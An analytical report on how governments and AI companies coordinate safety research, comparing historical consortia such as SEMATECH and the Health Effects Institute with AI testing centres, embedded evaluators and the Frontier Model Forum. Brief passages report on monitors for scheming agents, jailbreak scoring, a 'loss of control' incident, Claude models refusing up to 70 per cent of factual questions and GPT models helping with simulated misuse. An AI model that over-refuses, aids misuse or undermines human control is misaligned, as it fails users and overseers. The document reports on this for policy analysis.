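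Critics fear that officials might alter findings to suit the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has done so, but it would be hard to detect under the present arrangement. The staff report informally, so there may be no record of any changes the White House requested. The centre publishes no reports, so outsiders also cannot compare its conclusions with those of AISI or the companies. Security justifies withholding particular details, but officials could still publish the test methods, a list of models tested, or a summary some months after release.

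### What the companies gave and what they kept

The voluntary arrangements quickly gave government testers access to unreleased models without a new law. Companies might have been less helpful if they had been forced to give that access, and testing goes better when their engineers explain the system and remove its safeguards. The ChatGPT Agent case also suggests that outside testers can find flaws a company's own staff have missed. It is a single case that OpenAI chose to publicise, but it is better evidence than a count of 40 evaluations whose results are mostly secret.

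Participation is uneven. Microsoft agreed to testing in May but has not signed the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but neither appeared in the testing announcements of 2024 or May 2026. Developers face no formal penalty for staying out, and the companies least interested in safety are probably the least likely to volunteer.

The arrangements have secured very little research. Companies lent models because testing was useful to them and cost them little. The government didn't offer them much money for work they would not otherwise do, or require them to do it. The largest identifiable American grant programme for AI safety research is still the one the NSF started with a philanthropist's help in 2023.

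The companies also kept the decision to release a model. A bad result may persuade a company to wait, especially one that fears export controls, but the company makes the choice itself. Companies also seem not to have always reported incidents to the government in time, since the Force warned them about late notification.

But government officials, not the companies, caused the greatest losses of 2026 when they dismissed the centre's director, took down its announcement and stopped its reports. The companies kept lending models, and at least one lobbied for the centre. The voluntary agreements gave neither the companies nor the public any claim on the centre's work, so nobody outside government had a right to object. Giving the centre power over companies would not fix this, and might make it worse if the White House could direct how that power was used. Congress could deal with the problem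 separately by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish its findings after a delay.

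## When did industries accept state coordination of their research?

Governments asked firms in other industries to share research with their competitors before they asked AI companies. British manufacturers began doing so during the First World War and American chipmakers in the 1980s. For more than forty years, car makers have helped pay for studies of whether exhaust fumes make people ill. In the 1970s, American companies followed federal safety rules on genetic engineering that did not legally apply to them. All four arrangements lasted, so they can show how industries came to accept coordination, but not how often governments' attempts at it fail.

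### The British research associations

When war broke out in 1914, Britain lost access to German dyes, optical glass and magnetos, which produced the spark in engines. Many British firms in such trades were too small to run their own laboratories. In 1916 a government advisory council proposed that firms in the same industry form a co-operative research association, with the state paying part of the cost.

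The government set aside £1m, known as the Million Fund, and published the scheme in 1917, according to The National Archives' *Department of Scientific and Industrial Research*. The government usually matched firms' subscriptions pound for pound for an agreed number of years. A new body, the Imperial Trust, held the money and could keep any unspent money at the end of the financial year. The associations therefore avoided the kind of deadline that seems to have shortened the first Alignment Project grants.

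Each association's member firms decided what it would study. The Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which The National Archives dates to December 1916, kept in close touch with the associations but had no control over them. The associations spent most of their money on improving their industries' products and processes, and on spreading scientific information to firms that had little.

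Firms that disliked the scheme could decline to subscribe, and many seem to have done so. The government meant the £1m to last about five years, at £200,000 a year, but it lasted fifteen, until 1932, at about £67,000 a year. Cautious officials may have caused some of the delay, but the fund matched firms' subscriptions, so the money couldn't be spent faster than firms subscribed. Large firms with laboratories had little reason to share results with smaller competitors. Small firms often employed nobody who could use the results, and the economist David Mowery later argued that this made the associations a poor substitute for research inside firms.

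The government intended the associations to support themselves eventually, but they never did. When the Million Fund ran out, the department funded them from its annual budget, and at the end of the Second World War ministers formally gave up the aim. By the 1960s there were forty associations. In the 1970s the government moved from general grants towards funding particular projects, and several associations survived the change. The footwear association, founded in 1919, still exists as SATRA. The welding association became part of TWI, the ceramics association became Lucideon, and the motor industry's association became MIRA, which the Japanese company Horiba bought in 2015.

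These survivors earn much of their income by testing products and advising individual clients, which is useful work but not what the Million Fund was for. If a government subsidised a shared AI safety laboratory that later supported itself by testing models for individual companies, most of the shared research would end with the subsidy, even though the laboratory survived.

### SEMATECH

By 1985 Japan had overtaken the United States as the world's largest producer of semiconductors, the chips that computers run on. The Defense Department feared that American weapons would come to depend on foreign suppliers. In August 1987 leading American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve how they made chips, which soon had 14 members. The 1984 antitrust law had already reduced the legal risk of joint research, and in December 1987 Congress authorised up to $100m a year in federal matching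 money.

Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). These limits favoured large firms. A company with sales of $50m would have paid 2 per cent, while one with sales of $3bn would have paid only 0.5 per cent. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical employees, for between six and 30 months, and several executives said that new methods spread most easily through these people.

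Some of the members' half of the money came indirectly from the government. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, asked members whether they had included their SEMATECH costs in the overheads they charged to other government contracts. Five of the 13 companies that replied said they had, for a total of at least $3.7m between 1987 and 1991, according to a report in GAO's *Federal Research* series. The sum was small compared with the roughly $100m a year that members contributed, but it shows how a matching scheme can count public money as private.

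SEMATECH's member companies controlled its research. Congress deliberately limited the Defense Department's power to change the programme, and GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) lists industry leadership among the main reasons it worked. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supervised the grants and had a non-voting seat on the board. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that using grants instead of contracts let SEMATECH change its plans without renegotiating fixed targets. DARPA had the most influence just before it released the first money. In May 1988 it got SEMATECH to promise that it would produce a detailed operating plan and spend at least a fifth of its budget on research done elsewhere.

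SEMATECH soon used its freedom to change its research plans. It had planned to spend more than 80 per cent of its budget in-house, mainly on building and running a model factory. In 1989 an internal study found that members intended to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. The suppliers might not have survived on so few orders, so SEMATECH began paying them to improve their machines. By 1991 about half its budget went to outside research, mostly by these suppliers.

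LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH over the change, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing ways to make more advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies. The consortium survived their departure, partly because members had to give two years' notice before leaving.

Smaller firms that had not joined SEMATECH objected to it. T.J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, called it an "exclusive country club" of large chipmakers, according to MIT Technology Review (2011). GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member companies, and most said they were too small to afford the $1m minimum. SEMATECH also initially made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members equipment developed with its help. It dropped this rule in 1991 after non-members and suppliers criticized it, and members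 kept only the right to order and receive the new equipment first.

GAO found in 1992 that SEMATECH was on schedule to show that a factory using only American equipment could make state-of-the-art chips. That would bring American manufacturers level with their Japanese competitors in equipment, though SEMATECH had originally promised to put them ahead. Its expensive failures included GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips, which closed despite a $75m investment from SEMATECH. The wider recovery of American chipmaking had several other causes, including a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

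GAO also complained that nobody had decided when the subsidy should end. SEMATECH's officials suggested continuing the subsidy until one of the largest members left because it no longer benefited enough. DARPA preferred to move the money to separate projects that it considered important for defence. SEMATECH's officials feared that this would replace research they could use in two or three years with research that would take ten years to apply.

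### Did members do less research, or just repeat less of it?

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure how SEMATECH affected its members' spending on research and development (R&D). They studied 71 American firms, including six members, between 1970 and 1993. For each firm, they calculated R&D spending, including SEMATECH dues, as a share of sales. They then compared members with non-members, controlling for each firm's age, its R&D spending in the previous year, lasting differences between firms, and industry-wide changes.

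Membership in the consortium was associated with R&D spending about 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales lower than it would otherwise have been. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7bn in 1991, so a fall of 1.4 points would be about $300m a year. The federal grant to the whole consortium was about $100m a year, so it could explain only about a third of that fall, even if every public dollar had replaced a company dollar.

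When firms in a research consortium spend less on research, their accounts don't show whether they have cut duplicate work or lost research that nobody else is doing. Suppose ten firms each spend 100 on research, including 10 to test the same new machine. If a consortium tests the machine once and charges each firm 1, each firm's spending falls to 91 and no knowledge is lost. Spending also falls to 91 if each firm instead drops 10 of long-term research, expecting the consortium to do it, and pays 1 in dues. But if the consortium does something else, the long-term research is no longer done.

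Irwin and Klenow favoured the explanation that members had stopped repeating each other's work. They asked all 14 companies how SEMATECH had affected their R&D budgets, and five replied. Three reported no effect, and two said it had made their research more efficient, so they could spend less. Members' profits as a share of sales also rose by 5 to 7 points relative to non-members', which is consistent with savings on R&D. The productivity figures varied too much to show whether members had learned more or less.

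Irwin and Klenow argued that if SEMATECH mainly saved its members money, the members had good reason to pay for it themselves and the government had no reason to subsidise it. In a second article, *Sematech* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), however, they accepted that some knowledge about making chips spreads to competitors, and that this might justify public support for research.

The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang (2003) rechecked the study in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found that 12 of its 71 firms were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. The study had also swapped two sets of results, and one reported fall of about a point was actually close to zero. An estimate that gave more weight to larger firms held up, at about 1.5 points. Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the results remained imprecise. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had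 probably reduced its members' R&D somewhat.

They also disputed what a reduction would prove, because sharing can make firms do more research. Suppose two firms each need to spend 60 on the same groundwork, then another 60 on their own product, which would earn 110. Neither will start alone, since it would spend 120 to earn 110. If they share the groundwork, each spends 30 on it and 60 on its own product, and makes a profit of 20. Together they now spend 180 on research, where before they spent nothing. Irwin and Klenow assumed that SEMATECH's projects replaced work that members would otherwise have done, but there was no direct evidence of how far this was true.

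SEMATECH's board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money, and the last appropriation, of $50m, came in fiscal 1996, according to *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, the consortium's final report. Flamm and Wang note that the member companies then paid in more than they had before. The companies clearly thought SEMATECH was worth the money. But they might have paid for it from the start, in which case the subsidy added little. The best argument for the subsidy is that in 1987 nobody knew whether fierce competitors could work together, and public money made it cheaper for them to find out.

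Evaluators of an AI safety consortium would face the same problem. Companies might cut their own safety spending because they had stopped duplicating each other's tests, or because they had handed an unprofitable duty to someone else. To tell the difference, evaluators would need to know which projects each company had dropped, and they would have to ask for that information before the consortium began.

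### The Health Effects Institute

In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry argued for years about how exhaust fumes affected people's health. Each side distrusted research the other had paid for. The companies had a legal reason to want better evidence, because the Clean Air Act barred them from fitting emission controls that created an unreasonable risk to health. In 1980 the EPA and the manufacturers founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, to fund studies that both could trust.

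The EPA and industry pay equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's core budget. The EPA gave $25m for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). If that covered five years, the EPA gave $5m a year, and the industry's matching share would have brought the total to about $10m a year, roughly CAISSI's annual budget. Many companies fund the industry's share, 24 of them by 1986, so no single manufacturer can threaten the institute by withdrawing.

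According to slides by the Health Effects Institute, the EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the institute's board, but the board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. A research committee, rather than the EPA or the sponsors, selects studies by open competition. A separate review committee examines the finished work, so the people who pick a study do not also judge whether it succeeded. The institute publishes every result together with the review committee's commentary. It also avoids recommending policies, a representative said in *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, an interview from India Environment Portal.

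The Alignment Project is less protected from its funders' influence than the HEI. It let funders score applications, whereas the HEI's sponsors lose their influence once they have agreed on a board. The HEI's publication rule also prevents a funder from delaying a paper.

The obvious objection was that the institute would go easy on car makers because they provided half its money. Members of Congress took this seriously enough to ask for an audit, published as GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), of the institute's structure, the quality and credibility of its research, and whether it had reduced disputes over the science. But good procedures could not settle the question without a case in which the institute's industry sponsors badly wanted a particular answer.

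The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, it found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville in Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage in Wisconsin. A second study, which used American Cancer Society data on about 550,000 adults, found that the death rate was 17 per cent higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least. The EPA relied heavily on the two studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

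Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data to check the results. The Harvard researchers refused to publish it because they had promised the participants confidentiality, but they agreed to let the HEI arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked samples of the data against original questionnaires and death certificates and repeated the published calculations. It then tried statistical methods and possible explanations that the original researchers had not considered.

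The HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000. Krewski's team reproduced almost all the original figures, including the 26 and 17 per cent, and the link between pollution and deaths survived most of the alternative tests. However, the link was stronger among people with less education. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and some of the estimates for particles fell when the team allowed for it or for similarities between neighbouring cities.

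This is good evidence that the institute was not controlled by its industry funders. Its car-making sponsors would have benefited from a finding that the studies were wrong, but it published the opposite. The reanalysis could not prove that fine particles cause deaths, because any flaw in how the original researchers collected their data would have affected both analyses. Critics could no longer claim that nobody independent had checked the figures, but the political argument continued. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose underlying data were not public, and a federal court threw the rule out within weeks.

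### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a virus might escape and spread disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how the work could safely resume.

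The government turned the scientists' proposals into conditions on its grants. On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's academic medical research, published guidelines that matched precautions to the danger of each type of experiment and prohibited a few experiments. The precautions included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air, and biological containment, which meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

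The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research took effect the day they were released for NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Everyone else was legally free to ignore them. NIH director Donald Fredrickson persuaded President Ford to create a committee of federal agencies that would agree on common rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The other agencies then required the researchers they funded to comply (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Companies working with their own money were still not covered.

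Scientists had most of the influence over the guidelines. An advisory committee made up mainly of researchers drafted and revised them, and a biosafety committee at each university checked that people followed them. Some biologists thought the rules were too strict for a danger that nobody had demonstrated, and others thought that NIH should not both promote the research and regulate it. Companies objected mainly to disclosure, because describing an experiment to a government committee might reveal a valuable process to competitors or weaken a patent claim.

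Nevertheless, many companies submitted their plans to NIH voluntarily. The threat of a law was probably the main reason. In July 1976, less than a month after the guidelines appeared, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure that all sectors followed them. In March 1977 the federal committee recommended legislation covering private research. A company that ignored the guidelines would have strengthened the case for a statute, which might have been stricter and would have been harder to change.

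Congress considered several bills but passed none, and meanwhile some states and towns made their own rules. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone in the city to follow the NIH guidelines. A company that already complied with the national guidelines could more easily satisfy local officials, and could argue for one set of rules everywhere.

Following the guidelines could also help a company defend itself in court if an employee fell ill. Compliance was fairly cheap for drug companies that already handled dangerous microbes, and young biotechnology firms relied on university scientists who already worked under the guidelines. NIH dealt with the main objection by creating a voluntary review procedure that protected companies' confidential information.

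Binding rules did not ensure compliance either. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved alternative. These scientists broke the rules even though they depended on NIH for grants. Some companies that did not depend on NIH may have done so too, and nobody was checking them systematically.

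NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than feared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the experiments. No epidemic followed, which may be partly due to the precautions, but the danger may also have been small to begin with. The relaxation gave companies a reason to stay in the scheme, because it showed that officials would remove restrictions that the evidence no longer supported.

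### Why the companies agreed

In all four cases, the companies faced something they liked less than cooperation. British manufacturers had lost their German supplies, and American chipmakers were losing customers to Japan. Car makers expected the EPA to regulate them even if the science was poor, and biotechnology firms expected a law. The pressure on the British manufacturers was the weakest of the four once the war ended, which may be why the Million Fund took so long to spend. A government that offers only money and a chance to collaborate should expect similarly slow progress.

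Officials also left the choice of research to people the companies trusted, which made the programmes acceptable but affected what they produced. SEMATECH's members chose work they could soon use themselves. That is reasonable for an industry trying to catch up with a competitor, but it would be a poor way to choose AI safety research, where the most valuable finding might be that a member's product is dangerous. The HEI is a better model for research into such dangers because its sponsors pay for the work without choosing it. SEMATECH's approach suits shared tools, such as software for running tests, where all the companies want roughly the same thing.

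Coordination was easier to accept because the companies could cooperate without giving away what they competed on. Chipmakers discussed the machines they bought from suppliers but kept their chip designs to themselves. Car makers do not compete on research into deaths from air pollution. Biotechnology firms could use the same safety cabinets and still race for the same gene. When shared work came closer to a firm's own advantage, as in NIH's reviews of company experiments, the government had to promise confidentiality first.

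These conditions plausibly explain the four successes, but the successes alone cannot prove that they do. Proof would require finding similar attempts that failed and showing that they lacked these conditions.

### Where AI is different

The leading AI companies are much richer than the public bodies they work with. SEMATECH's $100m a year in federal money equalled about 4.5 per cent of what the six members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on R&D in 1991. AISI's yearly budget equals only about 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses, which cover more than research. AISI's funding is unlikely to change what such a company studies, although it can help a university group a great deal.

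Car makers could easily have paid the EPA's half of the HEI's funding themselves. They needed the EPA because it was going to write the rules, and it would find it harder to dismiss a study that it had helped to commission. NIH similarly had influence over companies that it did not fund. The wealth of AI companies therefore does not rule out a bargain, but the state has to offer them something other than money. For example, it could agree to accept the results of a jointly funded safety test as evidence of compliance with a later rule. The state would have much less to offer if it had promised not to make rules.

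Secrecy is a harder problem, because an AI safety institute would depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, as AISI does, even if its board were independent. HEI researchers could measure the air and consult death records without a car maker's permission. The AI institute's founding agreement would have to guarantee access for several years, including after an embarrassing result.

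SEMATECH partly solved the problem of sharing information that its members did not want to reveal. In "blind benchmarking", companies submitted about 50 measures of their performance, and each could recognise only its own figures in the results. CSIS describes one member that discovered it was paying more for electricity than any other and used the data to negotiate a lower price. AI companies could use the same method to compare how often their monitors miss a misbehaving agent. Their figures would be less anonymous in a small group, though, because a company in a group of three would see only two unlabelled figures besides its own, compared with 13 in a group of 14, and might well guess which is which.

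AI also changes faster than these institutions worked. The HEI reanalysis appeared about three years after the EPA set the limits that had provoked the dispute, but it was still useful because the air people breathe changes little from year to year. A three-year study of a particular AI model would probably appear after the company had replaced it. The reanalysis was slow partly because the team checked original records and tried many methods. That thoroughness is also why people believed the results, so an AI institute cannot simply promise to do the same work in a month.

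An AI institute could still study questions that outlast a particular model, such as whether a type of monitor works on several generations of AI agents. NIH similarly wrote rules for classes of experiment instead of for each new organism. It substantially revised them within three years, which would still be slow for AI. Biologists had also made NIH's job easier by stopping the experiments that worried them before anyone had written the rules, and no AI institute can assume that AI researchers will do the same.

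## Why do AI companies cooperate, and where do they refuse?

AI companies have cooperated most readily when it required little of them. They give testers access to their models, pay modest sums into research funds and agree on ways to measure danger. They resist cooperation that would show outsiders how they train their models, let an evaluator publish without their consent, or give officials control over what a model will do.

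### What the companies gain

OpenAI's $7.5m gift to the Alignment Project shows how little joining can cost. According to Sherwood News (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer said its annualised revenue passed $20bn in 2025. The gift is less than 0.04 per cent of that, or a little over three hours' revenue. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so OpenAI's actual 2025 sales were lower, but even if they were only $10bn, the gift would be under 0.1 per cent of them.

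In return, a company gains legitimacy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report on it. Such reports may also reassure investors, which matters because the leading companies hope to go public at very high valuations. OpenAI announced its own evaluators in November 2026, the week California sued it over safety incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had promised the programme two months earlier, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted it, but a company being sued over safety has every reason to want independent evidence about its practices.

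Companies that join early also influence the standards others will have to meet. OpenAI said that nobody has yet set standards for evaluators who work inside AI companies, and that it would share what it learns to help establish good practice (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sharing these lessons is helpful, but it also means OpenAI will help write the standards used to judge its own programme.

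Companies also want the threat information that only governments hold. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons. The classifier sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones, and in early tests it sorted 96 per cent correctly.

Some companies also cooperate in the hope of lighter rules. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal testing centre. If a government agreed to this, the relief could be worth far more to a company than anything it had paid into a research fund. Voluntary cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a company would support binding rules, and it may be part of a campaign against them.

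### Coordination without a government

The companies also run some joint work themselves, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. That October, the four companies set up a research fund with the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and three foundations. The fund totals more than $10m, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5m to 11 projects, an average of about $455,000 each, out of over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, which began as a British non-profit, received money to build monitors that look for scheming by AI agents but don't examine the model's internal workings. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

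An earlier project shows that companies will sometimes pay for unwelcome findings. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, helped to create it. Götting and colleagues published the test in 2025 and reported that expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on the test. The results were evidence that o3 might give dangerous help, and OpenAI had helped to pay for the work that produced them.

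The Meridian Institute, an independent body, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The companies' own forum has managed the money since. The forum plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, which suggests that nobody is replenishing the fund. Three of the 11 second-round grantees, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British AI firm Faculty, now also evaluate OpenAI or Anthropic. The grants were too small to buy their loyalty, but the overlap shows how few organisations can do this work.

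The Frontier Model Forum's members find it easier to agree on measurement. Their new framework for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Companies can use the scores to fix the worst flaws first and compare findings, without revealing how they train their models. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

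OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results, including the unflattering ones. They relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards to make the tests more informative. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

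That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two competitors could therefore keep joint safety work separate from a commercial dispute, at least when the work involved only models that any customer could already use. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to another agreement to test each other's models.

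### The quarrel over unreleased models in 2024

Giving a government a model before release is harder, partly because it could delay the launch. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading AI companies had agreed to pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that by February 2024 the companies were asking AISI what the tests involved, how long they would take and how AISI would give feedback.

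In April, Politico reported that most leading developers still had not given AISI early access to their newest models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not satisfy a separate set of testers in every country.

Both men had a point. AISI was less than six months old, and a developer that finds a serious problem in the last week before a launch has to choose between an expensive delay and an embarrassing release. But the companies had publicly accepted the principle, and then did not carry it out because of these practical objections. Sunak could only keep asking, because he had no law to compel them.

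The dispute eased within months. Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the British and American institutes tested later models together, which partly answered Clegg's complaint. Companies also began sharing unfinished versions so that testing could run alongside development. OpenAI said in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Testing an early version saves time, but further training can change the model's behaviour, so someone still has to check the final one.

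### The September pledges

By 2026 the debate had moved from whether outsiders could inspect models to whether they could inspect how companies make them. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI developers to slow down. He also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise and said outsiders would get "employee-like access".

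The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the supporters of a slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Companies that supported the essay did not commit to a particular timetable, so the evaluators are the easiest part of the essay to check.

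Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. The companies feared losing trade secrets, including through evaluators who might take them to a competitor. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

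On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and access to its internal systems. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, including Apollo Research, six of whose people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. The terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), NPR and Apollo's own statements.

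| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, and there is no access to its internal Slack messages |
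| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic has kept its promise more fully, though so far mainly with METR. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and those at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. That is a reasonable way to begin with a new partner, but for now SecureBio cannot publish "without editorial control".

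OpenAI's programme is useful but falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, although it can ask to speak to others. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. An approved list seems likely to leave out the employees who would say the most awkward things. The right to explain such limits in public makes them tolerable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as essential to the arrangement.

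Of the other three assessors, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions), and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI performs after training and, in 2027, how their results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares to contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, so the shortfall may be temporary.

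### Secrets that are also safety evidence

Companies can often protect a trade secret without weakening a safety finding, but sometimes the finding is itself a trade secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest case. In an 11-week study that began before the September pledge, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

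METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

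His second reason is serious, since a recipe for faster AI research would increase the danger that METR was studying. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, and readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed to any particular deletion. A government institute could help if its staff had the right to read the full report in confidence. They could then say whether the missing evidence supported the conclusions, without making that evidence public. This would work only if Anthropic trusted the institute to keep the evidence secret and the public trusted it to speak up if the evidence was weak.

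A researcher who can examine a model's weights may find behaviour that conversation with the model does not reveal, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Companies therefore have a good reason to refuse to send weights to an outside laboratory. That reason is much weaker when the researcher works on the company's premises and uses its computers, as METR's staff now do.

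### Findings as evidence

A company also has to consider that an evaluator's report could help people who sue it. When California sued OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". It is unclear whether the state relied on any outside evaluator's findings, but METR and Redwood Research had already published a report on the attack that any lawyer suing OpenAI would want to read.

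OpenAI allowed that investigation but was slow to provide everything the investigators needed. The investigators had planned two days at the company but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last visit. They praised the access they eventually got and said that the editing had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from confidential information that OpenAI redacted. They also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgement in writing and editing the report.

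This admission is more worrying than the redactions, because readers cannot tell when an evaluator softened a sentence before the company asked. A legislature could reduce the pressure by limiting how litigants use such reports. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can still use many of the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for AI would reduce the legal risk to a company of being candid. It should cover only the evaluators' conclusions, or a company could keep damaging facts out of court by showing them to an evaluator first.

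### When the official is also a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the best-known refusal of 2026, but it concerned the use of a product. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to loosen Claude's safeguards because he feared the department might use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and in March the government formally declared it a supply chain risk under two laws.

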